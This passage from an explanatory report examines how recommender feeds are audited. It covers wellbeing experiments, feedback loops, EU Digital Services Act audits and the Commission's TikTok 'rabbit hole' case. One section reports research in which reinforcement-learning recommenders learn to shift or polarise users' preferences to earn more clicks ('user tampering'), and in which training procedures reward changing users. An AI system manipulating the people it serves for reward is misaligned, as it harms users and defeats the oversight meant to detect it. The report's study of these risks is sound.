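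| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Fell by 0.027 standard deviations |

The null results from 2020 are compatible with the small effect in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, even without considering that the experiments changed the feed in different ways. With the margin of error Cunningham gives, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.027 only about 40% of the time.

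### Effects that these experiments would miss

All of these experiments measured average effects, which can hide severe harm to a few people. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching on the algorithm lowered wellbeing by 0.03 standard deviations, a fall too small to distinguish from zero. The average would have fallen by the same amount if the algorithm had lowered wellbeing by a full standard deviation for 3% of users and had no effect on everyone else. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the experiment could not have ruled it out. Gauthier and colleagues also say their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between groups of users.

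The people most at risk may also be missing from these studies. The participants were adults who had agreed to take part, and their average age in Gauthier and colleagues' sample was about 50. For the experiment on reshared posts, Facebook showed invitations to 14.6 million users, and 1.3% consented. Participants in the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. The extension could not change feeds in phone apps, so researchers can't yet use this method to study teenagers who watch TikTok on their phones.

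Nobody could ethically assign that fifteen-year-old to see more self-harm videos. An experiment that showed some teenagers fewer would be much easier to defend, and it could plausibly be modeled on Piccardi and colleagues' reduced-exposure experiment. But the platform would probably have to run it, and many of the teenagers most at risk would need a parent's consent to join.

Researchers also have to decide which outcomes to ask about. Naming them in advance stops researchers from searching through hundreds of answers for one that happens to look significant, but they miss effects on anything else. Gauthier and colleagues found a political effect because they asked about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities. They would have reported none if they had asked only about party loyalty and feelings towards the other side. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw, and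 anyone with access could search those for kinds of content that nobody had thought of in 2024. But researchers can't go back and survey the participants about things they didn't ask at the time, such as how they were sleeping.

Experiments on individual users can also miss how a ranking affects the people who write the posts. Munger, a political scientist, argues that the largest effects are on these producers, because audience feedback shapes what they make. One possible example is the Polish party whose staff estimated that its posts became more negative after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. If Facebook had first tested the new formula on a random 1% of users, the party would have had little reason to change its posts for so small an audience. The experiment would have shown how people reacted to posts written under the old formula.

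## Can an audit catch harms that build up over time?

A recommender influences the people who use it, and its ranking model then learns from what they do. Because of this feedback loop, a series of recommendations can do harm even if each one is harmless. One video about eating less probably hurts nobody, and a second probably doesn't either. If a fifteen-year-old comes to harm between October and March, part of the evidence is how their tastes changed over those months, which a recording of one day's feed doesn't show.

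### Twenty viewings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has two types of video. A user clicks type A with probability 0.50 and type B with probability 0.52. Each viewing of B makes the user slightly keener on B, while viewing A changes nothing:

chance of clicking B = 0.52 + 0.01 × (number of times the user has viewed B)

A system that only maximises the next click always shows B, and after 20 viewings the chance of a click on B has risen to 0.72. On day one, an auditor would find a two-point difference and a ranking that follows it. The auditor would find no plan to change users in the code or memos, because nobody had one. An audit after the twentieth viewing would find a user who likes B and a feed full of B, which looks like good service. To detect the drift, an auditor would need measurements from both times and some idea of what the user would have wanted without the feed.

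The first step of a gradual drift is the hardest to measure. Auditors who wait can detect the drift with fewer users, but it continues in the meantime. An audit needs about 10,000 users per group to distinguish a rate of 0.50 from 0.52, and about 80 to distinguish 0.50 from 0.72, according to the formula for comparing two rates.

The loop closes when the company retrains the model on these clicks. The new version may predict that new users who resemble this one are likely to click B, and so show them B because of a taste that the old version helped to create.

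Whether this is harmful depends on B, which could be a new hobby or extreme dieting. The example also ignores that people get bored, so at this rate the user would be certain to click B after 48 viewings.

### The next click and the next month

If B starts at 0.48 instead, a next-click system always shows A and the user never changes. But a system trained to maximise total clicks over 20 viewings would show B. It would get slightly fewer expected clicks on the first two viewings, catch up by the fifth, and finish with 11.5 expected clicks instead of 10. The extra clicks come from changing the user. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its reward over a sequence of actions, can produce strategies like this without anyone suggesting them.

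*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls this user tampering. Under its definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Showing B at 0.48 meets that definition, but showing B at 0.52 does not, because B would get more clicks even if tastes were fixed. Since showing B at 0.52 shifts the user's tastes just as much, an audit that looked only for tampering would miss that harm.

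Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated readers, each of whom received 30 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They programmed partisans to become more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's, an effect loosely based on research into polarisation. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned a three-stage strategy. It first tested which way a reader leaned, then showed mostly articles from the other side, which the reader seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed articles from the reader's own side, which the reader was now more likely to click. It did not do this to centrists, whose tastes it could not shift. A crude alternative, which tried sources at random and then stuck with the most-clicked one, earned similar rewards, so polarising readers had brought the algorithm little benefit.

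Training a recommender only on immediate rewards does not always prevent it from changing its users or driving some away. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a recommender can become more accurate either by predicting its users better or by altering its user base in these ways until those who remain are easier to predict. Some training procedures keep the system from acting on the incentive to alter its user base, which then stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues designed two tiny "unit tests" to find out when a system acts on it.

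In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Compared with cooperating, defecting always adds half a point to the program's present reward but takes a full point off its next one. A program trained only on its present reward should always defect, so one that cooperates has learned to respond to the long-term incentive.

Ordinary training methods almost always passed. Failures became common when the researchers added population-based training, an outer procedure that trains many copies of a model and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. The researchers had not changed the reward, but copies that happened to cooperate tended to score better when the procedure compared them, so it kept them. The researchers mostly prevented this by rotating the copies between environments, so that no copy benefited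 from its own earlier cooperation.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender whose readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but also changed the readers' interests faster and further. Rotation did not work well here. The researchers built the shift in interests into the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how much real readers change. But it shows that an auditor who reads only a system's training objective could miss the part of the training process that rewards changing people.

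### Estimating drift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate such changes before they deploy a recommender. The company trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can infer their preferences and predict how these will develop. It then runs the new recommender on the simulated users and compares the result with a baseline:

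drift = sum over chosen items of (engagement under the new preferences − engagement under the baseline preferences)

In the first example, 20 viewings of B bring 12.3 expected clicks from the changing user, but would have brought 10.4 if the user's tastes had stayed as they were on day one, so the drift is 1.9 clicks. Carroll and colleagues also use a second baseline, the preferences that people would develop under a random recommender, which they call "natural". A random feed would show B half the time and raise the user's taste for it half as fast, so the drift on this baseline is 0.95 clicks.

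They compared several recommenders on simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, judged by starting preferences | Same items, judged by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-run engagement, with a penalty for drift | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-run engagement got the most engagement, from items users would on balance have disliked at the start. The system trained for immediate engagement shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. Penalising drift reversed the pattern and reduced engagement by about 30%.

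These figures use exact knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences change, which no company has about real people. Estimates from the learned model were less accurate but still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting that would reward manipulation, and that they had to assume a rule for how preferences turn into choices. A company could partly check that rule by testing its predictions on choices left out of the training data. In the simulation, a wrong rule made those predictions worse. But a company could never check the inferred preferences, because it observes only what people choose.

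### Which kind of system do platforms use?

The recommenders that outsiders know most about rank items mainly by users' immediate responses. X's formula adds up predicted reactions to each post, and Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a similar design at one of China's largest short-video platforms. Some systems are trained for long-run return instead, but the public evidence on them is older and more limited. Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube, Meta and others that brought significant gains in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to adopt reinforcement learning, but one of the two papers they cite is about how often to deliver a product, not how to rank a feed. These sources don't establish how much of today's feeds such systems rank.

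The distinction may matter less than it seems, because companies select for long-run results in another way. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year and use the results to estimate which changes will do best over months. This resembles the outer procedure in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Each model may learn only to predict the next click, while the company keeps the versions it expects to bring people back. Some of those versions may work by changing people's tastes, though the workshop did not examine this.

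### What happened on real platforms

Some of the best field evidence of a feedback loop comes from the Chinese platform's attempt to persuade users to go to bed. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

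Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the campaign week, and eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher than in the comparison group. Luo and colleagues think the ranking model had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and had rarely tested it. The campaign produced the missing data, and the model adjusted. In the following eight weeks, the campaign group's feeds contained 3.9% more videos about games, 1.6% more about people's looks and 2.4% fewer about books. These changes are small: the share of videos about looks, for instance, rose from 1.98% to about 2.01%, too little to notice in a single feed.

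The evidence that the model caused the lasting effect is indirect. If the celebrity videos had changed people's tastes, an unaltered model would also have recommended different things afterwards. Users played a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations suited them better or that they had become keener. The effect is also surprisingly large for at most one boosted video in a feed of about 400 a day, and fewer than one in five of the campaign group received a reminder. Total use of the app returned to normal after about six weeks. Under either explanation, an auditor who arrived after the campaign could not have learned from the ranking rule what had started the change.

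Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) found no sign of a related danger, that better recommenders push viewing towards blockbusters and niche titles and away from those in between. Their experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, covered 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the starting version of the recommender, while the other received every update. The updates increased viewing and moved it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on niche titles.

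The authors all worked for Netflix, and 60 days is short compared with the years over which someone's taste might change. They also measured how viewing was spread across the whole catalogue, which can hide what happens to individuals. If two people each play half jazz and half rock, and one switches entirely to jazz and the other to rock, the platform's totals stay the same. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found a similar pattern in an experiment on Spotify, where personalised recommendations narrowed what each person consumed and made users less like one another. In simulations for *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a feedback loop steadily reduced the variety of each person's choices, even though a comparison at a single point in time could suggest the opposite.

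Most short tests correctly show the direction of the long-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare and were overrepresented in the published literature because they make better stories.

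They listed changes to the quality of content as one of the exceptions, and these changes matter most for finding harm. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer protections against low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

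All of these results concern business measures, by which a user who was miserable but still scrolling would count as a success. Research on real users provides little evidence about longer periods. Even the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, which found no significant effect on wellbeing, covered only a small part of the time that many people spend using a feed.

### Long-term holdout groups

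The most direct way to measure drift is a long-term holdout, in which a company withholds a feature or a ranking change from a random group for months or years. In the toy example, the company would keep some users on a feed that always showed A. After 20 rounds, it would find that those users had a 0.52 chance of clicking B, compared with 0.72 for the other group. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment.

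A holdout is accurate only if each person's feed affects that person alone. If the dieting videos that one teenager watches change what a whole class talks about, classmates in the holdout group will change too, and the measured effect will be too small. A company could check for this by holding out entire schools or towns as well as scattered individuals. The results can also mislead if the people who leave differ from those who stay. If a feed makes some users so unhappy that they quit, those who stay will look contented. Comparing how many people leave each group would reveal part of that problem, and surveying those who left would reveal more.

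New users would make a better holdout group than long-standing ones. On X, accounts that people had followed because of the ranked feed kept influencing them after they switched it off, so long-standing users would enter the holdout with much of the effect already in place. The ranking that everyone else receives also keeps changing, so a difference after two years reflects hundreds of updates and may be impossible to trace to one of them.

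Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment. *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022) gives the example of testing whether more novel recommendations make people happier. A company would have to make intrusive changes to its software and might lose revenue, and it could still measure happiness only through proxies such as clicks and ratings.

### Asking how the feed would respond

An alternative is to ask how a feed would change if its user behaved differently. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, start from a person who watches only dog videos, even when offered others. An auditor who measured only the variety in this person's feed would blame the recommender for a taste that is the person's own. They therefore define a measure of the user's control:

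reachability of an item = highest probability of the system recommending it, over all permitted changes to the user's history

The auditor limits how much of a user's history may change. If no change to a job seeker's search history within that limit would make a suitable vacancy appear, that vacancy is out of reach. A companion measure, stability, is low when a few other users could greatly change a person's recommendations by behaving differently. A small group can then manipulate what strangers see.

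Akpinar and colleagues considered only the next recommendation. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended both measures to sequences of ratings. One version rewrites a user's last few ratings, and the other changes the next few and lets the system respond after each. In tests on film ratings, longer sequences gave users more power over their own recommendations and other people more power to disturb those recommendations.

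Some of these calculations require retraining the system on altered data, which an auditor of TikTok could not do. An auditor using test accounts can change only what those accounts do next. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this on YouTube when they switched bots with far-right histories to moderate videos.

Reachability also assumes that users could respond to recommendations in any way. After 20 viewings of B, the user in the toy example could bring back A by ignoring B for a while, so A still counts as reachable. But this user now clicks B 72% of the time and may not want to ignore it. Because the measure only tests whether users can change their feed, it misses cases where the feed has changed whether they want to. To check how far the assumption holds, an auditor could recruit people who want less of some type of content and record how many succeed.

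### Repeated audits and simulated users

Test accounts are poorly suited to detecting gradual harm, even when an audit is repeated every few months. A bot programmed to click B 52% of the time will still do so after 20 viewings, because it has no tastes that could change. Repeated tests with bots can therefore show that the platform has changed, but not that its users have. For example, researchers who reran older audits of TikTok got different results because the platform had changed.

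Auditors can use donated data to follow the same people over time. But if they attribute changes in people's tastes to the feed, they assume that the tastes would otherwise have stayed the same, which is doubtful for teenagers. To check this, they need to compare the donors with similar people who were shown a different feed, preferably assigned at random, as in the holdout.

Simulated users can change without anyone getting hurt, but they change only in ways their designers or training data determine. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a newest-first feed by assuming that people would see only the prominent accounts they had retweeted in the previous month. This assumption leaves out accounts that people read without retweeting. In the simulation, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user.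 In the real experiment on X, switching the algorithm off reduced engagement by an amount too small to distinguish from chance, though the two studies measured engagement differently.

Language models may make more flexible stand-ins for real users. In *SimUSER* (2025), researchers gave 50 simulated users a recommender that offered only action and horror films. The longer these users scrolled, the higher they tended to rate those genres, particularly after 20 pages. The result is plausible because people often come to like what they see repeatedly, but the language model may have been reproducing descriptions of that effect in its training data. The researchers call for more validation.

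A good test of simulated users would be to have them predict the result of a long experiment on real people, using a language model whose training data did not include the experiment. The sleep-reminder campaign would be a hard test, because the obvious prediction, that people would go to bed earlier, was wrong.

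## Do legally required audits look for these harms?

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms to look for harms they did not intend. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Under Article 34, a platform must assess its systemic risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how the design of the platform's recommender contributes to them. Under Article 35, the platform must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Under Article 37, it must pay an independent auditor each year to check whether it has met these and its other duties.

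The auditor therefore has to judge whether the platform has properly searched for harms and responded to them, but doesn't have to search for harms itself. The law gives little guidance on how to judge the platform's work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requires evidence that is reliable, relevant and sufficient to support reasonable conclusions, but Solarova and colleagues note that it has set no specific thresholds. For instance, no rule sets how many dieting videos a feed may recommend in a row before a safeguard counts as ineffective.

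Auditors have filled the gap with methods they already knew. Three accountancy and consulting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The ones that Solarova and colleagues studied followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts. It offers five ways to gather evidence, which an auditor could apply to TikTok's "not interested" button:

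- Inspection: read the button's specification or a sample of its code.
- Observation: watch an employee use it.
- Inquiry: ask a manager how it works.
- Confirmation: obtain evidence about it from a third party.
- Re-performance: press it and see what happens.

These methods suit accounting controls, because an approval procedure that works in March will usually still work in June. A platform, however, may retrain its ranking model many times in those three months. The Commission has since complained that TikTok's button stops working after a while, so an auditor who tested it only once might have approved it.

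### One law, three kinds of check

Solarova and colleagues compared EY's 2024 audit reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's report on TikTok. They examined duties narrower than those on systemic risk, which made it easier to see how auditors tested the same rule on different platforms.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
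| Show no profiling-based advertisements to known minors | Reported validating how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of a Commission investigation |
| Allow no advertisement targeting based on sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could choose only from permitted options | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested whether software blocked forbidden keywords |

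Only YouTube's auditors reported checking whether a user's choice changed the recommendations. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, though the two platforms differ in their users and how people use them. TikTok's auditors, from KPMG, were the most open about what they could not establish, and TikTok received worse conclusions than platforms whose auditors made confident claims with little published support.

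*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found similar differences across more platforms. Pinterest's auditor read code and model documentation to see whether opting out of profiling affected the recommender. Snap's auditor checked whether the company had tested and approved a sample of its systems according to its own policies. X's auditor had planned substantive tests but lacked the resources to run them. Chapman, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, considers the YouTube audit the most robust on outcomes and suggests that others copy it.

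Solarova and colleagues find this check less convincing because EY did not report how much the recommendations changed. The option would have had an influence even if switching off personalisation had replaced only one video in a hundred. Even a thorough version of the check would show only that the setting works, not whether the feed was harming anyone who left personalisation on.

The companies also helped to define the tests. EY, which audited Facebook, wrote that many obligations needed the provider's "own legal determination, benchmark and/or definition of ambiguous terms". For example, platforms must explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders, and TikTok took this to mean "broad categories of signals". An auditor who accepts that definition has no reason to ask how heavily TikTok weights viewing time.

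Solarova and colleagues want audits to include test accounts. To check the ban on profiling minors for advertisements, they suggest running accounts aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with the same interests for perhaps 20 days, then counting the advertisements that match those interests. They would conclude that a platform profiles minors unless the younger accounts received statistically significantly fewer. This would measure behaviour, but the decision rule is flawed. A platform that had cut such advertisements could still fail if the test used too few accounts to detect the difference. With enough accounts, a platform that only halved them could pass, although the law bans all such profiling.

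### Systemic risk, the hardest part to audit

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews the first audit reports, all nineteen of which cover Articles 34 and 35. Auditors mostly checked whether the platform had followed procedure by documenting a risk assessment, linking each risk to a safeguard and keeping its paperwork in order. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own assessment. None of those three said that a particular feature should have had one, which would have required judging how much risk is too much.

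For four platforms, including TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, the paid auditors declined to give an opinion on these articles about systemic risk because the Commission was already investigating. Their industry group had advised them to decline because the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

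X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored that advice. It was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk, partly because X had not properly analysed its recommender's influence. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach. X had counted the policy as a safeguard without considering that it might also create risk. X refused to implement FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

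The second round of reports was published in late 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* shows that the share of positive conclusions across all obligations rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Compact takes this as a measurable improvement in compliance. The figures come from KPMG, which audits TikTok, and they omit withheld opinions, since the positive, qualified and negative shares add up to 100%. BDO declined to judge duties on which FTI had given X negative conclusions, so those conclusions could disappear from the count without any change at X. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* also shows that the most frequent failures in the second round concerned content moderation, such as the handling of complaints, rather than what recommenders do.

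Reviews of the platforms' own assessments are harsher. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how the 2025 reports dealt with risks to elections and public debate. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concluded that the assessments in their current form are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability. All three organisations campaign for civil rights or democracy and want stricter oversight.

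By the start of December 2026, platforms had published many of that year's reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most now compare the platforms' protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors a benchmark that the companies did not write. For example, the auditor FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

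### From a risk to a measurement

An audit could start from a possible harm instead of a company's procedures. Meßmer and Degeling proposed such a method in 2023, before any platform had undergone a DSA audit. Its four steps are planning the audit, defining risk scenarios, developing measurements and evaluating the results. A risk scenario turns a broad legal category, such as harm to minors' mental health, into a specific chain of events that an auditor can test.

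For TikTok, the auditor might begin by consulting teenagers and psychiatrists and choosing to study the For You feed. They might then settle on a scenario in which a fifteen-year-old who feels low lingers on sad videos, the recommender shows more of them, pressing "not interested" does not stop them, and the teenager's mood gets worse. Each step needs its own measurement. The results below are invented.

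| Link in the scenario | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lingering brings more sad videos | Test accounts that linger on sad videos, compared with accounts that linger on football | 30% of the feed after a week, against 3% |
| The button does not stop them | The same accounts press "not interested" on every sad video | 10% the next day, 27% a week later |
| Real teenagers receive such feeds | Donated data or the platform's own records | 2% of fifteen-year-olds have feeds that are at least 25% sad videos |
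| The videos worsen their mood | An experiment that shows some volunteers fewer of them | Unknown until someone runs it |

Finally, the auditor compares these results with limits chosen beforehand. With a 15% limit, the button would pass on the first day and fail a week later. The first two measurements would be enough to question the safeguard, even though the fourth, which concerns the effect on teenagers, is still missing. An auditor who had only read TikTok's policy on repeated content would have none of these measurements.

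Solarova and colleagues object that the method still relies on conventional techniques such as code reviews, document analysis and interface tests. That seems to be a problem with the choice of measurements, since the scenario above works well with test accounts. A more basic limitation is that the method only covers scenarios somebody has already thought of.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed breached the DSA. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes this as potentially harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess this risk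 adequately, as Article 34 requires, and of failing to take effective measures against it, as Article 35 requires. It can establish both breaches without proving that the feed made any particular person ill.

In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials said they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". They were concerned that such videos may look harmless one at a time but do damage in chains of hundreds or thousands. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

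The Commission also judged TikTok's safeguards by their effect on the feed. It found that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques did not do enough to break up runs of similar videos, and that refreshing the feed helped only briefly. The Commission says the "not interested" button is weak because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's stated wish to see less, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release at length.

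Officials are keeping the specific test methods secret because a platform that knew them could pass the tests without reducing the harm they are meant to detect. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the investigators' choices affected the result, and seemingly minor choices have reversed findings in other audits. TikTok has the right to examine and challenge the evidence.

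TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture and commitment to safety, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The dispute is therefore partly about how much a feed changes when someone uses those controls, and for how long, both of which can be measured.

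*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok had already acknowledged the risk in its 2025 assessment, under the name "Concentrated Content". TikTok accepted that recommendations based on past engagement could narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing could harm their well-being even if every video followed the rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also included extended use and dangerous challenges. It rated the category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

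TikTok supported the lower rating partly by citing the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm, suicide and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules, so, as Isola points out, removals do not show whether someone still receives a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also did not state how much repetition it tolerates. It reported how many people had used the tools that users control, but not whether their feeds changed.

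An independent auditor might have caught this mismatch between the safeguard and the evidence for it, but in the first round of audits KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's compliance with Articles 34 and 35. The Commission found the problem itself, in more than one year's report. When it issued an earlier preliminary finding about TikTok's addictive design in February 2026, an official told RTÉ that there were "really serious shortcomings" in several of TikTok's risk assessments.

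The Commission now wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, rely more on what users explicitly say they want, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time might not be enough, because someone in distress may also like the videos or search for more. The Commission has not specified what the regular tests should involve, according to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. The group would prefer an independent audit with published results.

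The Commission has not yet decided the case. If it confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The German group estimates that the fine could reach €10 billion, based on the revenue of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The group also notes that the Commission could order interim measures before the case ends if users faced serious harm. The case has already lasted more than two and a half years. A similar investigation of Instagram has been open since May 2024 without a preliminary finding on rabbit holes.

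### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act also makes platforms assess risks to children, including those from their algorithms, but it does not require a yearly audit by a private firm. Instead, the regulator, Ofcom, can demand information about how an algorithm works and require a company to pay for an expert's report. In its code of practice, Ofcom also asks platforms to keep content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. This is closer to a rule about outcomes than the DSA's general duty to mitigate risk.

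In the United States, much of the evidence has come from lawsuits, in which courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. *Measuring Risk I*, from KGI, the institute where Chapman works, compared such documents with the European risk assessments of Meta and TikTok. It found significant gaps between the companies' public claims about reducing risks and the internal evidence of what they did.

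One internal review at TikTok concerned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Such a group would let TikTok measure directly whether the changes reduced that exposure. Isola found that TikTok's European assessment lacked this evidence. Withholding the changes also left millions of people without a safeguard that the company thought they might need. Lawsuits can expose such decisions, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

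### Do audits help or get in the way?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has argued that regulating technology companies through audits can do more harm than good. A company that passes an audit gains legitimacy, even if the audit covered only what the company was willing to have measured. Audits can also take the place of simpler design rules, because a government that has ordered an audit appears to have acted. And they require outsiders to prove that a product is harmful, when the law could instead forbid the practice that causes the harm.

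The DSA's early record supports part of this argument. X was able to replace a critical auditor. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors become dependent on the companies that pay them. Albert thinks even a critical audit such as FTI's could entrench procedure at the expense of substance.

Chapman sees the first round's inconsistency as a normal problem for a new law. Regulators could define the key terms, set minimum standards for evidence and require every auditor to check outputs, as YouTube's auditor did. The Commission's guidelines on minors are already a step in this direction. Solarova and colleagues also want to keep conventional audits, because test accounts can't show whether a company has adequate staff, security or complaint procedures.

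Platforms would still pay their auditors under better standards, so a second check by someone the platform cannot replace would still be necessary. The Commission does this now, and the DSA's data access rules may eventually let outside researchers do part of it.

The TikTok case is also evidence against the claim that audits necessarily displace rules about design. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. Officials said their TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. However, the regulator running that investigation could demand internal documents and threaten a fine, and the yearly audits have not yet produced anything comparable.

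## Can outside researchers get the data they need?

The European Commission could demand TikTok's internal documents under the DSA, but academics and journalists have had to work with whatever platforms offered, and platforms have been offering less. In 2023, Twitter withdrew its free research interface, which let programs collect posts in bulk. The next year, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). TikTok runs a research interface, but *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) calls it "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

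These closures badly hurt research on what people post but mattered less for research on recommenders, because even the best of these tools supplied posts, not feeds.

### Why posts are not enough

Records of posts don't show who saw them or how viewers reached them. Suppose a researcher collects all 1,000 videos about extreme dieting that a platform carried last month, and the videos had a million views in total. The records would be the same whether a million people saw one video each or 10,000 fifteen-year-olds saw a hundred each. They would also be the same whether the recommender supplied nearly all of the views or hardly any, with the rest coming from searches and shared links.

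To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs exposure logs, which record which items the platform showed to each user, when, and through which part of the system. But the logs alone are not enough to establish whether the system amplified those items or what effect they had.

| Question | Data that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Who receives long runs of dieting videos? | Exposure logs for individual users, with their ages |
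| Did the ranking add to those runs? | The items the system considered but did not show, and the weights and settings in use that day |
| Did a safeguard shorten them? | Results of the experiment in which the platform tested it |
| Did the viewers feel worse? | Internal surveys, linked to the same people's feeds |

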